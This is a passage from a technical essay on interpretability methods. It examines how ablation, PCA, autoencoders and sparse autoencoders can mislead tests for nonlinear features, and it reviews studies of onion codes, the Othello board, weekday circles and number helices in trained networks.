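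Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to noise in the model's design. The original network places its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a connection carries them past the neurons to the output. The directions overlap slightly, so each input arrives mixed with small amounts of the others. The neurons have to correct for this as well as compute the ReLUs, which makes their real target

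y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small mixing weights.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this target so they could vary M. When M was zero, the network didn't beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When M was random, the advantage returned, and it grew with the size of the mixing weights until their standard deviation reached about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing, its error immediately returned to the level of the obvious strategy. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions along which M has the strongest effect. So the improvement came from approximating Mx, a linear function of the inputs, rather than from computing extra ReLUs.

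Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that 0.0833 is the right baseline only when M is zero, so it's unclear how large the advantage is with mixing. They also haven't fully explained the trained network. A solution they built by hand from M beats 0.0833 over a range of mixing strengths, but the trained network does better. Neither problem affects the results without mixing, which are the strongest evidence against the original interpretation.

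The same task can produce real computation in superposition if the training objective changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. (Heimersheim also worked on the paper by Bhagat and colleagues.) The fourth power gives large errors much more weight. Suppose one strategy leaves errors of 0 and 1 on two features, and another leaves 0.75 on both. The first has the lower total when errors are squared (1 against 1.13), but the second has the lower total when they are raised to the fourth power (0.63 against 1).

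The network trained in this way handled all 100 inputs about equally well. It gave each input a "codeword", a set of five to seven neurons that respond to it, and each neuron belonged to several codewords. The codewords and three numbers are enough to rebuild the network with about 1.1 times its original loss. The three numbers are the weight from an input to neurons in its codeword, the weight from an input to all other neurons, and the scale of the output. Hand-designed codewords did almost as well, at about 1.1 to 1.2 times the original loss. These results are good evidence that the codewords and three numbers capture most of what the network does.

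*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) treats the disagreement as one about which decoding interface a trained network maintains, meaning how it makes its features readable. In the original toy model, ablating neurons would have raised the error, which might have looked like proof that the network was computing 100 ReLUs. But part of that increase would have come from the network no longer correcting its own noise. Before running an ablation, a researcher should check how well the network does the intended task when nothing else contributes to the score.

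### When the layer has already discarded the information

Compression can also cause the opposite error, in which removing g looks harmless because the layer no longer contains the information. Suppose the one-dimensional layer stores only h = s and the network guesses m. The layer has no nonlinear part to remove, so ablation does not increase the loss, even though the network fails at half its task. Ablation would give the same result in a layer (s, m) that stores both features linearly, but the loss before ablation would be lower, which distinguishes the two cases.

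The drop in performance from ablation may therefore grow and then shrink as a layer gets wider. A very narrow layer discards m, a slightly wider one packs it nonlinearly, and a wide one gives it a separate direction. Elhage and colleagues saw three similar outcomes in their experiments on superposition: a feature was not represented, shared a dimension with other features, or had its own dimension. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt. Their experiments varied the sparsity and importance of the features rather than the width of the layer, and their codes were linear, so the rise and fall is only a prediction for nonlinear codes.

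Wide layers discard information too. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that deep networks for images and language compress their representations from layer to layer. In convolutional image networks, for example, the number of dimensions the activations occupy grows in the early layers and then falls sharply. The networks may be removing variation that doesn't matter for the task.

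Suppose one layer stores s(1 + m), the next unpacks it, and a third keeps only m because the task doesn't require s. Removing g from the third layer doesn't hurt performance, even though the network depended on a nonlinear code two layers earlier. A researcher who tests only late layers could miss every such code.

*When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how neurons encode probabilities, distinguishes this kind of loss from a milder one. In "representational compression", a layer deletes irrelevant information. In "readout compression", the layer keeps the information but places it outside the directions that a linear readout uses. An ablation may have no effect in either case. A nonlinear probe can help tell them apart, since it should fail if the information was deleted and may succeed if it is still there.

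### Retraining at several widths

The most direct control for packing is to retrain the network with the tested layer at several widths, keeping the later layers the same. If the network uses the nonlinear code only to save room, the performance drop from ablating it should fall to zero once the layer is wide enough, but the drop should remain if the later computation needs the nonlinear form. Each width needs several seeds, because one narrow network might pack its features as s(1 + m) and another as s + m − ½.

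*Controlling Superposition* comes close to this design. In its experiments, networks learned to compress images of handwritten digits into 8, 16, 32 or 64 numbers and then rebuild them. The compressed layer used the same kind of adjustable ReLU as the image classifiers in *Nonlinear Advantage*, whose slope for negative inputs can be set anywhere from 0 (an ordinary ReLU) to 1 (linear). Changing the slope after training increased the error less in wider networks. Yet networks trained with a slope of 1 from the start also reached fairly low errors, so the task didn't need the nonlinearity at that layer.

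*Controlling Superposition* takes the smaller damage in wider networks as a sign that they use less superposition. That is plausible, but wider layers may also be damaged less because they store the same information several times. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it measured reconstruction error, not how the layer encoded particular features.

Comparing layers of different widths within one network is a poor substitute for retraining, because the layers also do different jobs. The same write-up describes changing the slopes in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The change did the most damage in two blocks. One had the fewest neurons, but the other was relatively large.

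Even a proper width experiment has two limits. First, a wide network may keep a packed code because nothing in its training discourages one, so if ablating the code still hurts performance, that doesn't prove the task needs it. Second, it is hard to know how wide a language model must be for the test. The result from Garg and colleagues suggests that the width needed for linear reading grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once, and nobody knows that number for language models.

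### Matching the information removed

A second control tests whether losing the same information in another way does as much harm. In the layer (s, m), a researcher can replace m with its average, ½. The network then keeps s but loses m, and its squared error rises by 0.25. Removing g from s(1 + m) has exactly the same effect. The loss of m therefore explains the whole increase in error from the ablation, without any contribution from the nonlinear form.

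The earlier control, a random change of the same length as g, doesn't control for this. Here g is always ½ or −½, so the control adds ½ or −½ to h at random. A nonlinear probe can still identify m on 75% of inputs after that change, but only at chance after g is removed. The two edits are the same size, but removing g destroys one bit of information, while the random change destroys half a bit.

A researcher could remove g from a trained network and measure how well nonlinear probes still recover each feature. They could then take a wider network that stores the features linearly, blur the same features until probes recover them only as well as in the first network, and compare the two losses. If removing g does much more harm than the matched blurring, lost information can't be the whole explanation. The extra harm may still not come from computation with the nonlinear form, because an edit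 can preserve information but put it where the next layer can't read it. For instance, multiplying h by 10 deletes nothing but would ruin the formula for m.

### Giving later layers the unpacked features

The researcher can also skip the packed code and supply the features to the later layers, each along its own direction. The unpacking layer is then unnecessary, so the researcher can remove it, retrain the remaining layers, and test whether they can do the task.

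The network that outputs s and m separately stores h = s(1 + m), and so does a network that only has to output the number s(1 + m). The second network doesn't need to unpack h, because h is already the answer and a linear output layer can copy it.

| Task | Squared error without g | Squared error of a linear layer that receives s and m |
|---|---|---|
| Output s and m | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output s(1 + m) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

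Removing g damages both networks equally. But when a linear layer receives s and m directly, it solves the first task perfectly, while the best it can output for the second is 1.5s. The first network used the nonlinear code only for storage, whereas the second network's code contained the product that its task required.

This comparison works only if the remaining layers have the same size and type as before. If the second network had extra ReLUs, it could compute the product from s and m, and the difference would disappear. The researcher must also know which features to supply, because leaving one out would make the later layers fail for a reason unrelated to the form of the code.

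### Whether unpacking is itself computation

A good objection to treating storage as a confound is that the formula for m takes the absolute value of a packed code, which is computation by any ordinary standard. The narrow network also fails without g, and its next layer reads the information in its nonlinear form, which is the third of the four claims in the first section.

The objection holds for that network. A full explanation of how it works has to include the packed code and the operation that unpacks it. Anyone who monitors the narrow layer with a linear probe will miss m, regardless of why the network stores it that way.

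But it doesn't support the fourth claim, that the task requires the nonlinear form, because the network with two dimensions does the same task without it. If the code exists only to save room, we should expect wider networks trained on the same task to be less likely to use it. It's also unclear whether the rippled curves on which language models store counts exist only to save room.

For interpretability, the most important difference is how long the network works with the packed code. In the puzzle network, a linear probe could read country again one layer after the bullseye, so a researcher who wants to monitor or edit a feature like that can use a different layer. But if a network combined packed features through many layers without unpacking them, linear methods could fail at all of those layers. Elhage and colleagues thought this case would be a fundamental challenge. Removing g from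 a single layer can't detect it, so the researcher has to follow the feature from layer to layer to see whether, and where, it becomes linear again.

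## How the analyst's dimension reduction confounds the test

A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers often reduce each activation vector to a few numbers before they plot it, probe it or look for its nonlinear part. This reduction can make a linear computation look nonlinear, even if the network itself did no compression. It can also discard a nonlinear part that the network needs.

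### How principal component analysis draws a circle

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). It first subtracts the average activation vector from every vector, a step called centring, and then finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The researcher keeps each vector's position along the first few components and discards the rest.

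Suppose a layer of eight units encodes eight compass headings. North activates units 1 and 2, north-east activates units 2 and 3, and so on round to north-west, which activates units 8 and 1. Each active unit has the value 1/√2, or about 0.71, so every heading's vector has length 1. Each heading has its own direction, which overlaps with the directions of its two neighbours (an inner product of 0.5 with each) and is orthogonal to the other five.

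These overlaps depend only on how far apart two headings are, so the principal components are waves around the ring. A wave that repeats m times gives heading θ the coordinates cos mθ and sin mθ. The variance along each of its components is proportional to

1 + 2 × 0.5 × cos(45° × m)

| Repeats around the ring (m) | Components | Value for each | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
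| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | Removed |
| 1 | 2 | 1.71 | 57% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.29 | 10% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The top two components are cos θ and sin θ, so the eight headings lie on a circle in the plot. The plot distorts the distances between them. In the full layer, north is 1 away from north-east and 1.41 away from every heading that isn't its neighbour, including south. On the plot, south is 2.6 times as far from north as north-east is.

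Very little overlap is needed to produce the circle. If the inner product between neighbours is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the plot is still a perfect circle, though the two plotted components hold only 31% of the variance. Without any overlap, every pair of components holds 29%, and PCA's choice of plane is arbitrary.

A researcher who trusts the plot can get the computation wrong. Suppose the network outputs +1 for north and south, −1 for east and west, and 0 for the diagonals. On the plot, north and south are opposite points of a circle, and so are east and west. By the averaging argument from the first section, a linear probe has the same average output on both pairs, so it can't compute this answer. The formula cos²θ − sin²θ can, which suggests that the network squares its coordinates. But in the full layer a weighted sum is enough:

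0.71 × (h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ + h₅ + h₆ − h₇ − h₈)

This sum depends only on the wave that repeats twice, which the researcher discarded. If they delete the circle from the full layer, the output doesn't change, and if they keep only the circle, the output is 0 for every heading.

Dimension reduction also changes the size of the nonlinear part. If the listed features are cos θ and sin θ, g accounts for 43% of the variance in the full layer but none of the variance on the plot.

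### The horseshoe effect

Researchers in other fields have known about such curves for decades. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* describes a common pattern in ecology, where samples that lie along a single gradient appear as a curve under PCA and several related methods. *Consequences of PCA graphs, SNP codings, and PCA variants* shows an example in oats, whose single gradient from spring to winter types appears as an arch on the plot.

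For positions on a line, the counterpart of the circle is an arch. If φ runs from 0° at one end of the line to 180° at the other, the first two components are roughly cos φ and cos 2φ. Since cos 2φ = 2cos²φ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* explains the arch in correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA, in a similar way. The first axis puts the samples in order, and folding that axis in the middle can produce a second axis that is uncorrelated with it.

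Shinn's paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* found more generally that PCA produces oscillating components from any signals that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that occur at different times, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Activations that change gradually along a text, a number line or a calendar could be smooth in this way. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*.

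A large share of variance in a few components isn't reliable evidence of a simple underlying structure either. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, studied large sets of drifting time series with no common factors. A few principal components still explained nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors wrongly indicated that a few existed.

The curve is still informative. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* found that simulated cells produced a horseshoe when their active genes shifted gradually from cell to cell, but not when the cells fell into separate blocks. It therefore concludes that the shape is not a mere artefact. That seems right, since an arch or a circle does show that neighbouring positions have similar activations. But both a code built on a circle and a set of overlapping directions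 have this property, so the curve doesn't distinguish between them.

### Variance and computational role

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a network can depend heavily on a direction with little variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks output both with perfect accuracy on new inputs.

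The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, averaging the results over ten seeds. The two features have the same role there, because the output layer reads each with a weighted sum. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to the group's later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

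When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network's activations, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four components. Dropping the top components instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature. They also confirmed that the network used both features. Moving the activations far enough along one feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input, without changing its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change.

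"Hard" refers to how the network computes the feature from its input. By the last layer, the feature has its own direction and is linear. But it is uncorrelated with each of the four inputs, so if a researcher lists those inputs as the features z, the hard feature's direction belongs to the nonlinear part g. Reducing the layer to two components deletes that part of g before the test begins. The network is then already at chance on the hard feature, so removing the rest of g can't make it worse.

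The gap arises mostly because networks learn the easy feature first and because the hard one can be computed in more ways, which spreads its variance over several patterns. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. When the researchers also counted the variance explained by every combination of the relevant inputs, the gap disappeared. The bias sometimes runs the other way. In some image networks, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and in networks trained with one common method and dropout, the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

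The 2025 paper shows that the bias also affects comparisons between networks. Networks trained only on hard features could look more like networks trained on easy features than like others trained on the same hard features. Lampinen and colleagues add that interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually use PCA or similar tools to choose what to intervene on. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step of the calculation has a definite meaning, but no simple analysis of the stored values would reveal it.

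The gap between a direction's variance and how much the model uses it can be even larger in a language model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Deleting the variation along them did no harm on a sample passage, while keeping only the top 32 components raised perplexity from 29 to 269. When Quemy pushed the activations a fixed distance along different directions, random directions moved the model's predictions nearly five times as far as the eight directions with the most variance did (0.56 against 0.12 nats).

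In the final layers of Pythia-70m and the Qwen models that Quemy tested, by contrast, the high-variance directions largely coincided with those that most affect the output. Even so, all six models needed 70–90% of the layer's dimensions to stay within 5% of their normal perplexity. A plot of two or three components therefore omits most of the dimensions these models need.

### Why an unequal autoencoder comparison is unfair

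A researcher who suspects a curved code may replace PCA with a nonlinear autoencoder. An encoder network reduces the activation vector to k numbers, called latents, and a decoder network rebuilds the vector from them. Even if k latents rebuild the layer's activations better than k principal components do, that does not by itself show that the network computes with nonlinear features.

A nonlinear autoencoder can outperform PCA with the same number of dimensions even when all the features are linear, because one real number can encode many features. Suppose a layer stores ten independent yes/no features along ten perpendicular directions of equal length. Each principal component explains 10% of the variance. An autoencoder with one latent could assign a different value to each of the 1,024 combinations and reconstruct every vector exactly, explaining 90 percentage points more of the variance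 than one principal component. A trained autoencoder may not find such an intricate code, but it can gain from simpler versions of it.

The decoder also adds structure. With one latent and a smooth decoder, the rebuilt vectors always lie on a curve, even if the original activations form a shapeless cloud. The decoder can also perform operations that the network never performs. For the layer (a, b, ab) described earlier, it can compute ab from a and b, so two latents rebuild the whole layer, whereas two principal components keep two-thirds of the variance. This layer does have a nonlinear part, but the autoencoder gives the same result whether or not the rest of the network uses ab.

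Dyer and Kording warn that flexible methods can produce structure that isn't in the data, as PCA does. They cite jPCA, which was designed to find rotations in brain activity and has produced them from data that have none.

Quemy's experiments show how much the choice of k matters. When each vector was compressed to 32 numbers, nonlinear compression beat every linear method at all eleven depths tested in GPT-2 small. At layer 0, the model's perplexity was 178 with nonlinear compression and 646 with linear. But at the final layer, linear methods, plain autoencoders and Quemy's own nonlinear method all needed the same number of dimensions to keep performance nearly normal. The advantage at small k is therefore weak evidence of how many dimensions the model needs. The tie at the final layer isn't evidence that the model lacks nonlinear features either, since a better autoencoder might have needed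 fewer dimensions.

### How sparse autoencoders break up a curve

A sparse autoencoder has far more latents than the layer has dimensions, but only a few are active for each input. Each active latent adds a vector in a fixed direction, so the autoencoder can rebuild a curve only from straight pieces.

The autoencoder can approximate a circle of radius 1 with eight evenly spaced directions, using one at a time. Each point is at most 22.5° from the nearest direction, so the average squared error is 5%. With 16 directions, it falls to 1.3%. Two perpendicular axes would describe the circle exactly, but most points need both, so a method that rewards using few directions at once may learn the eight or 16 directions instead.

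Neither an autoencoder nor PCA alone can distinguish a true circle from the compass layer, which has a separate direction for each heading. An autoencoder limited to one active direction could find eight directions in a true circle, and it would also find eight in the compass layer. PCA produces a circle in both cases.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem at Goodfire, a company that researches the insides of AI models. They distinguish three outcomes:

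- **Compact capture:** a small, fixed group of directions covers the flat subspace around the curve and serves as its coordinates.
- **Shattering:** nearly separate sets of directions cover different stretches of the curve.
- **Dilution:** many directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In the first experiment, sparse autoencoders were trained on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Compact capture was best when about four directions were active per input, with shattering below that number and dilution above it.

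They then tested five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. The reconstruction of each shape kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the shape's number of dimensions, as dilution predicts. When the concept was years, some directions responded to the last digit and were active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives a simpler example, in which one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a temperature curve.

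This makes it harder to test a nonlinear feature one direction at a time. Deleting one direction may do little harm because others cover the same stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues also point out that steering along one direction pushes activations off the curve, and that two training runs may divide the same curve differently. Lampinen and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders may capture low-variance features poorly because they are trained to minimise squared error.

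To find the groups, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of directions tends to be active together or apart after accounting for the others. In a small test with three shapes and three directions for each, this separated the shapes much better than comparing the directions' angles. Simply measuring how often directions are active together also worked well. The Ising model recovered known shapes and suggested a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. They consider regrouping a workaround because many directions respond to a mixture of things.

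Their evidence that the curves exist is less secure than their evidence about the autoencoders. It comes partly from PCA plots, which can show curves produced by overlapping directions. In an experiment, they also moved activations gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that the activations affect the output, but not that the model uses the curve, because moving from north to north-east in the compass layer would also change a linear output smoothly.

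### Comparing at equal information

An autoencoder and PCA should be compared at the same number of bits, rather than the same number of dimensions. The researcher can limit the bits by rounding each latent or component to one of L levels, so that k of them carry at most k·log₂L bits. The table compares the bits needed to rebuild three of the example layers exactly.

| Layer | Variance kept by two principal components | Bits with a linear decoder | Bits with a nonlinear decoder |
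|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate yes/no features | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| (a, b, ab) | 67% | 3 | 2 |
| Eight compass headings | 57% | 6 | 3 |

With equal information, the autoencoder's apparent advantage on the ten separate features disappears, while its advantage on (a, b, ab) remains, as it should. But it also keeps an advantage on the compass headings, because only one heading occurs at a time and a nonlinear decoder can exploit that. So equalizing information removes the gain from packing several features into one number, but the remaining difference can still come from how features occur together.

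### Putting linear data through the same pipeline

A researcher can measure that remaining difference with simulated data. They build an artificial layer from fixed directions with the same overlaps as the real ones, and make the features occur together as often as they do in the real data. They then apply the same PCA, autoencoder and plots to both layers. If a circle or an advantage for the autoencoder also appears in the artificial layer, it isn't evidence of nonlinear computation.

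A researcher can make such data simply from the split h = b + Wz + g(z) + e. For each input, they keep b + Wz, leave out g(z), and add the remainder e from another input chosen at random. The new layer is linear in the listed features and has the same amount of leftover variation. But the random choice removes any link between e and z, so a difference from the real layer could come from that link as well as from g.

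Shuffling the labels is a weaker control. If the researcher randomly reassigns the compass headings among the inputs, all eight averages move towards the overall average and the circle disappears, but this would happen with any code for the headings, curved or not. The control can show that the activations depend on the heading, but not that they encode it as a circle.

### Ablating in the full space

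None of these comparisons shows what the later layers use, so the final test has to be an ablation. It should change only the part under study and leave the other dimensions in place. If Q keeps the chosen components and removes the rest, the researcher splits the centred vector h into Qh and h − Qh, edits Qh, adds h − Qh back unchanged, and then adds the average back. The puzzle solver's radial edits to the bullseye worked this way.

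Running the later layers on Qh alone tests a different network, one without whatever the reduction discarded. In the compass example, that network outputs 0 for every heading, so editing the circle can't show how the original network computes its output. The researcher should also do the reverse, removing Qh and keeping the rest. If the output stays the same, as it does in the compass example, the network can produce it without the curve on the plot.

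Applying the same principle to a sparse autoencoder means ablating the whole group of directions that covers a curve and adding back the reconstruction error so that it doesn't count as damage. Even then, the damage could come from deleting the linear part of the curve's coordinates, so a test for a nonlinear feature still has to remove g(z) alone, estimated across all the layer's dimensions.

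## What the tests have found in trained language models and recurrent networks

The best-known studies of curved and circular codes in trained networks mostly swapped or overwrote a whole code instead of removing only its nonlinear part g(z). So for each result, we have to work out whether it shows a nonlinear feature or a multidimensional linear one.

### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

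The strongest candidate for a nonlinear code comes from very small networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. A GRU carries a list of numbers, called its state, from one step to the next. At each step it mixes in new content, and gates with values between 0 and 1 control how much. While repeating the sequence, the network receives its previous output as input. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, and even the smallest repeated about 95% of sequences without error.

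After the last symbol, the network's state has to hold the whole sequence. The researchers first guessed that each position had its own subspace, and used distributed alignment search to find these subspaces and swap them between sequences. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both guesses failed for the two smallest network sizes. The researchers based a third guess on how the gates behaved. In the largest networks, different groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, whereas in the small ones all the gates closed gradually together, so each symbol seemed to enter the state at a smaller scale than the one before.

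To test this, the researchers learned a vector E for each symbol and a scale s for each position, and replaced the symbol at position j by adding

sⱼ · (E_new − E_old)

to the state. (Each entry of the state has its own scale.) The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the predicted sequence, averaged over five networks.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
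| Swap a subspace for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swap subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace a symbol at its position's scale | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The standard deviation between networks was at most eight percentage points, so the failure of the linear swaps in small networks is not due to a single random seed. When the researchers fixed the parameters that let the scale change exponentially with position, accuracy was only 21%.

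A toy version with a single number shows how such a code works. Let three symbols x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 or −1, and store them as

h = x₁ + ½x₂ + ¼x₃

The sequence +1, −1, +1 gives h = 0.75, whose sign gives the first symbol. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.25, whose sign gives the second, and adding ½ leaves 0.25, whose sign gives the third. Similarly, in the GRU, the symbol with the largest scale determines the first output. When that output comes back as input, the network removes the symbol from the state, so the next symbol has the largest scale. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

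The toy code is a sum of fixed directions scaled by x₁, x₂ and x₃, so it is linear in those features and g is zero. Yet the best linear probe, a threshold on h, reads the second symbol correctly only 75% of the time. The trained networks seem similar. The vector that replaces one symbol with another depends only on the position and the two symbols, and such edits could hardly work so well unless the symbols' contributions roughly added up. The code is therefore close to linear if we use a yes/no feature for each symbol at each position. Subtracting g should then do little damage, though nobody has measured this.

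Csordás and colleagues describe the code in other variables. The direction stands for the symbol and the length for its position, which makes position a nonlinear feature. Both descriptions are correct. Onion codes are a counterexample to the claim that a linear probe can read every feature in a network, but not to the claim that networks write features by adding fixed directions. In the networks with 64 numbers in their hidden state, linear probes failed, as did ordinary nonlinear probes that predicted the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one symbol before reading the next succeeded.

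This study has the best compression controls discussed here, because it compares networks of different sizes trained on the same task. Networks with larger states relied more on linear subspaces, as we would expect if the small networks used onion codes to save room. Storing 30 symbols in nine positions takes 270 distinguishable directions if each combination has its own, but only 30 with an onion code. The scaled edits also worked in large networks, but that doesn't mean those networks use onion codes too. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate the large networks' gates, because those also close in order.

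In a second control, networks with states of 64 numbers or fewer did not receive their own outputs. They stored the positions in linear subspaces, and the linear swaps worked on them, so a small state has enough room for a linear code. The onion code appears when the state is small and the network can also use its own output to remove one symbol at a time.

### The Othello board

By contrast, the Othello model from the first section had a code for the board that looked nonlinear at first. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) probed the model for the board state, and also edited that state inside the model and could, in some situations, control its moves. This was evidence that the model used the code as well as contained it, and most claims of nonlinear features lack evidence of use.

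*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the model, once each square was described as "mine", "yours" or "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe for these variables works even on a single-layer model. The success of the first edits did not show that the model used a nonlinear code, because an edit guided by a nonlinear probe can succeed by moving the activations along a linear direction.

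Removing g would have given the wrong answer here too. If a researcher lists a stone's colour and the player to move as the features, "mine" is their product, so its direction lies entirely in g. Removing g would then erase the model's representation of the board and ruin its play, even though the feature the model reads is linear. The researcher could have caught this mistake by training a linear probe only on moves by one player. On those moves, colour and "mine" are the same variable up to a sign, so the probe should read both.

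### Weekdays and months

The best-known case in language models is the circular representation of weekdays. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is", 49 about weekdays and 144 about months. Mistral answered 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

To test whether the models used the circles, the researchers fitted a circle to the activations on the word "Monday", within the top five principal components. They moved the activation's position in the circle's plane to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day, and usually more than copying all five components. When they moved the position over the whole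 plane, the answer depended mainly on the position's angle.

This is good evidence that the position in the plane is enough for the later layers to identify the day the question is about. It is not evidence of a nonlinear feature, because the plane's two coordinates are linear features and the researchers edited both together. The presence of a circle also doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly.

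Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that idea in Llama-3.1-8B, with supporting sensitivity experiments in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Clock times moved Llama's weekday activations by at most 6.3° around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

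They then steered the activation halfway towards the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance outside the weekday plane, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by 1.1 to 1.8 hours. So Llama represents the time of day in a different direction from the day of the week, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

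Ordinary text gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. Activations for the same day were widely scattered and might have seemed to fill the gaps between days, but most of the scatter came from the preceding text. When the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of all seven versions, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The preceding text had moved all seven days by about the same vector, so the context and the day add together roughly as they should in a linear code.

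One finding does look like a nonlinear feature. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. Its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller when the two days were equally likely than when the day was definite, but it stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days. This distance, like the radius of the two rings, therefore represents how definite the day is, regardless of which day it is.

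But the experiment shows only that this information is present. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher would have to move the activation inwards or outwards without changing its angle, as the puzzle solver did with the bullseye, and check whether the model's later predictions become less or more definite. The model could also represent uncertainty linearly in another direction.

### Numbers on a helix

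Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a curved code for whole numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On their account, the activation for a number a is a fixed matrix multiplied by a list of nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first value increases steadily with a, while each cosine and sine repeats every T numbers. For example, the pair with T = 10 depends only on the last digit of a. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and the researchers also call the combination with four circles a helix.

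To test the fit, they ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the fitted vector for the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the largest rise produced by the right number's real activation. The principal components and the polynomial also had nine dimensions.

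| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Is a odd or even (a mod 2) | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The percentages for the odd-or-even task mean less than the others, because the real activation raised the logit by only about 1 there. For addition, the helix did better than all three alternatives. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the curve's flexibility alone doesn't explain this result. Removing the helix's dimensions did roughly as much damage as removing the whole activation. But the helix did worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so the models probably represent something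 about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix a nonlinear feature and evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis. They are right that the code is nonlinear if we list only the number a as a feature. The straight part is then Wz, and most of each circle belongs to g. The models probably use g in this sense, since preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would add much less accurately with the straight part alone. But if we list the nine values instead, the same code is linear, because each value scales a fixed direction.

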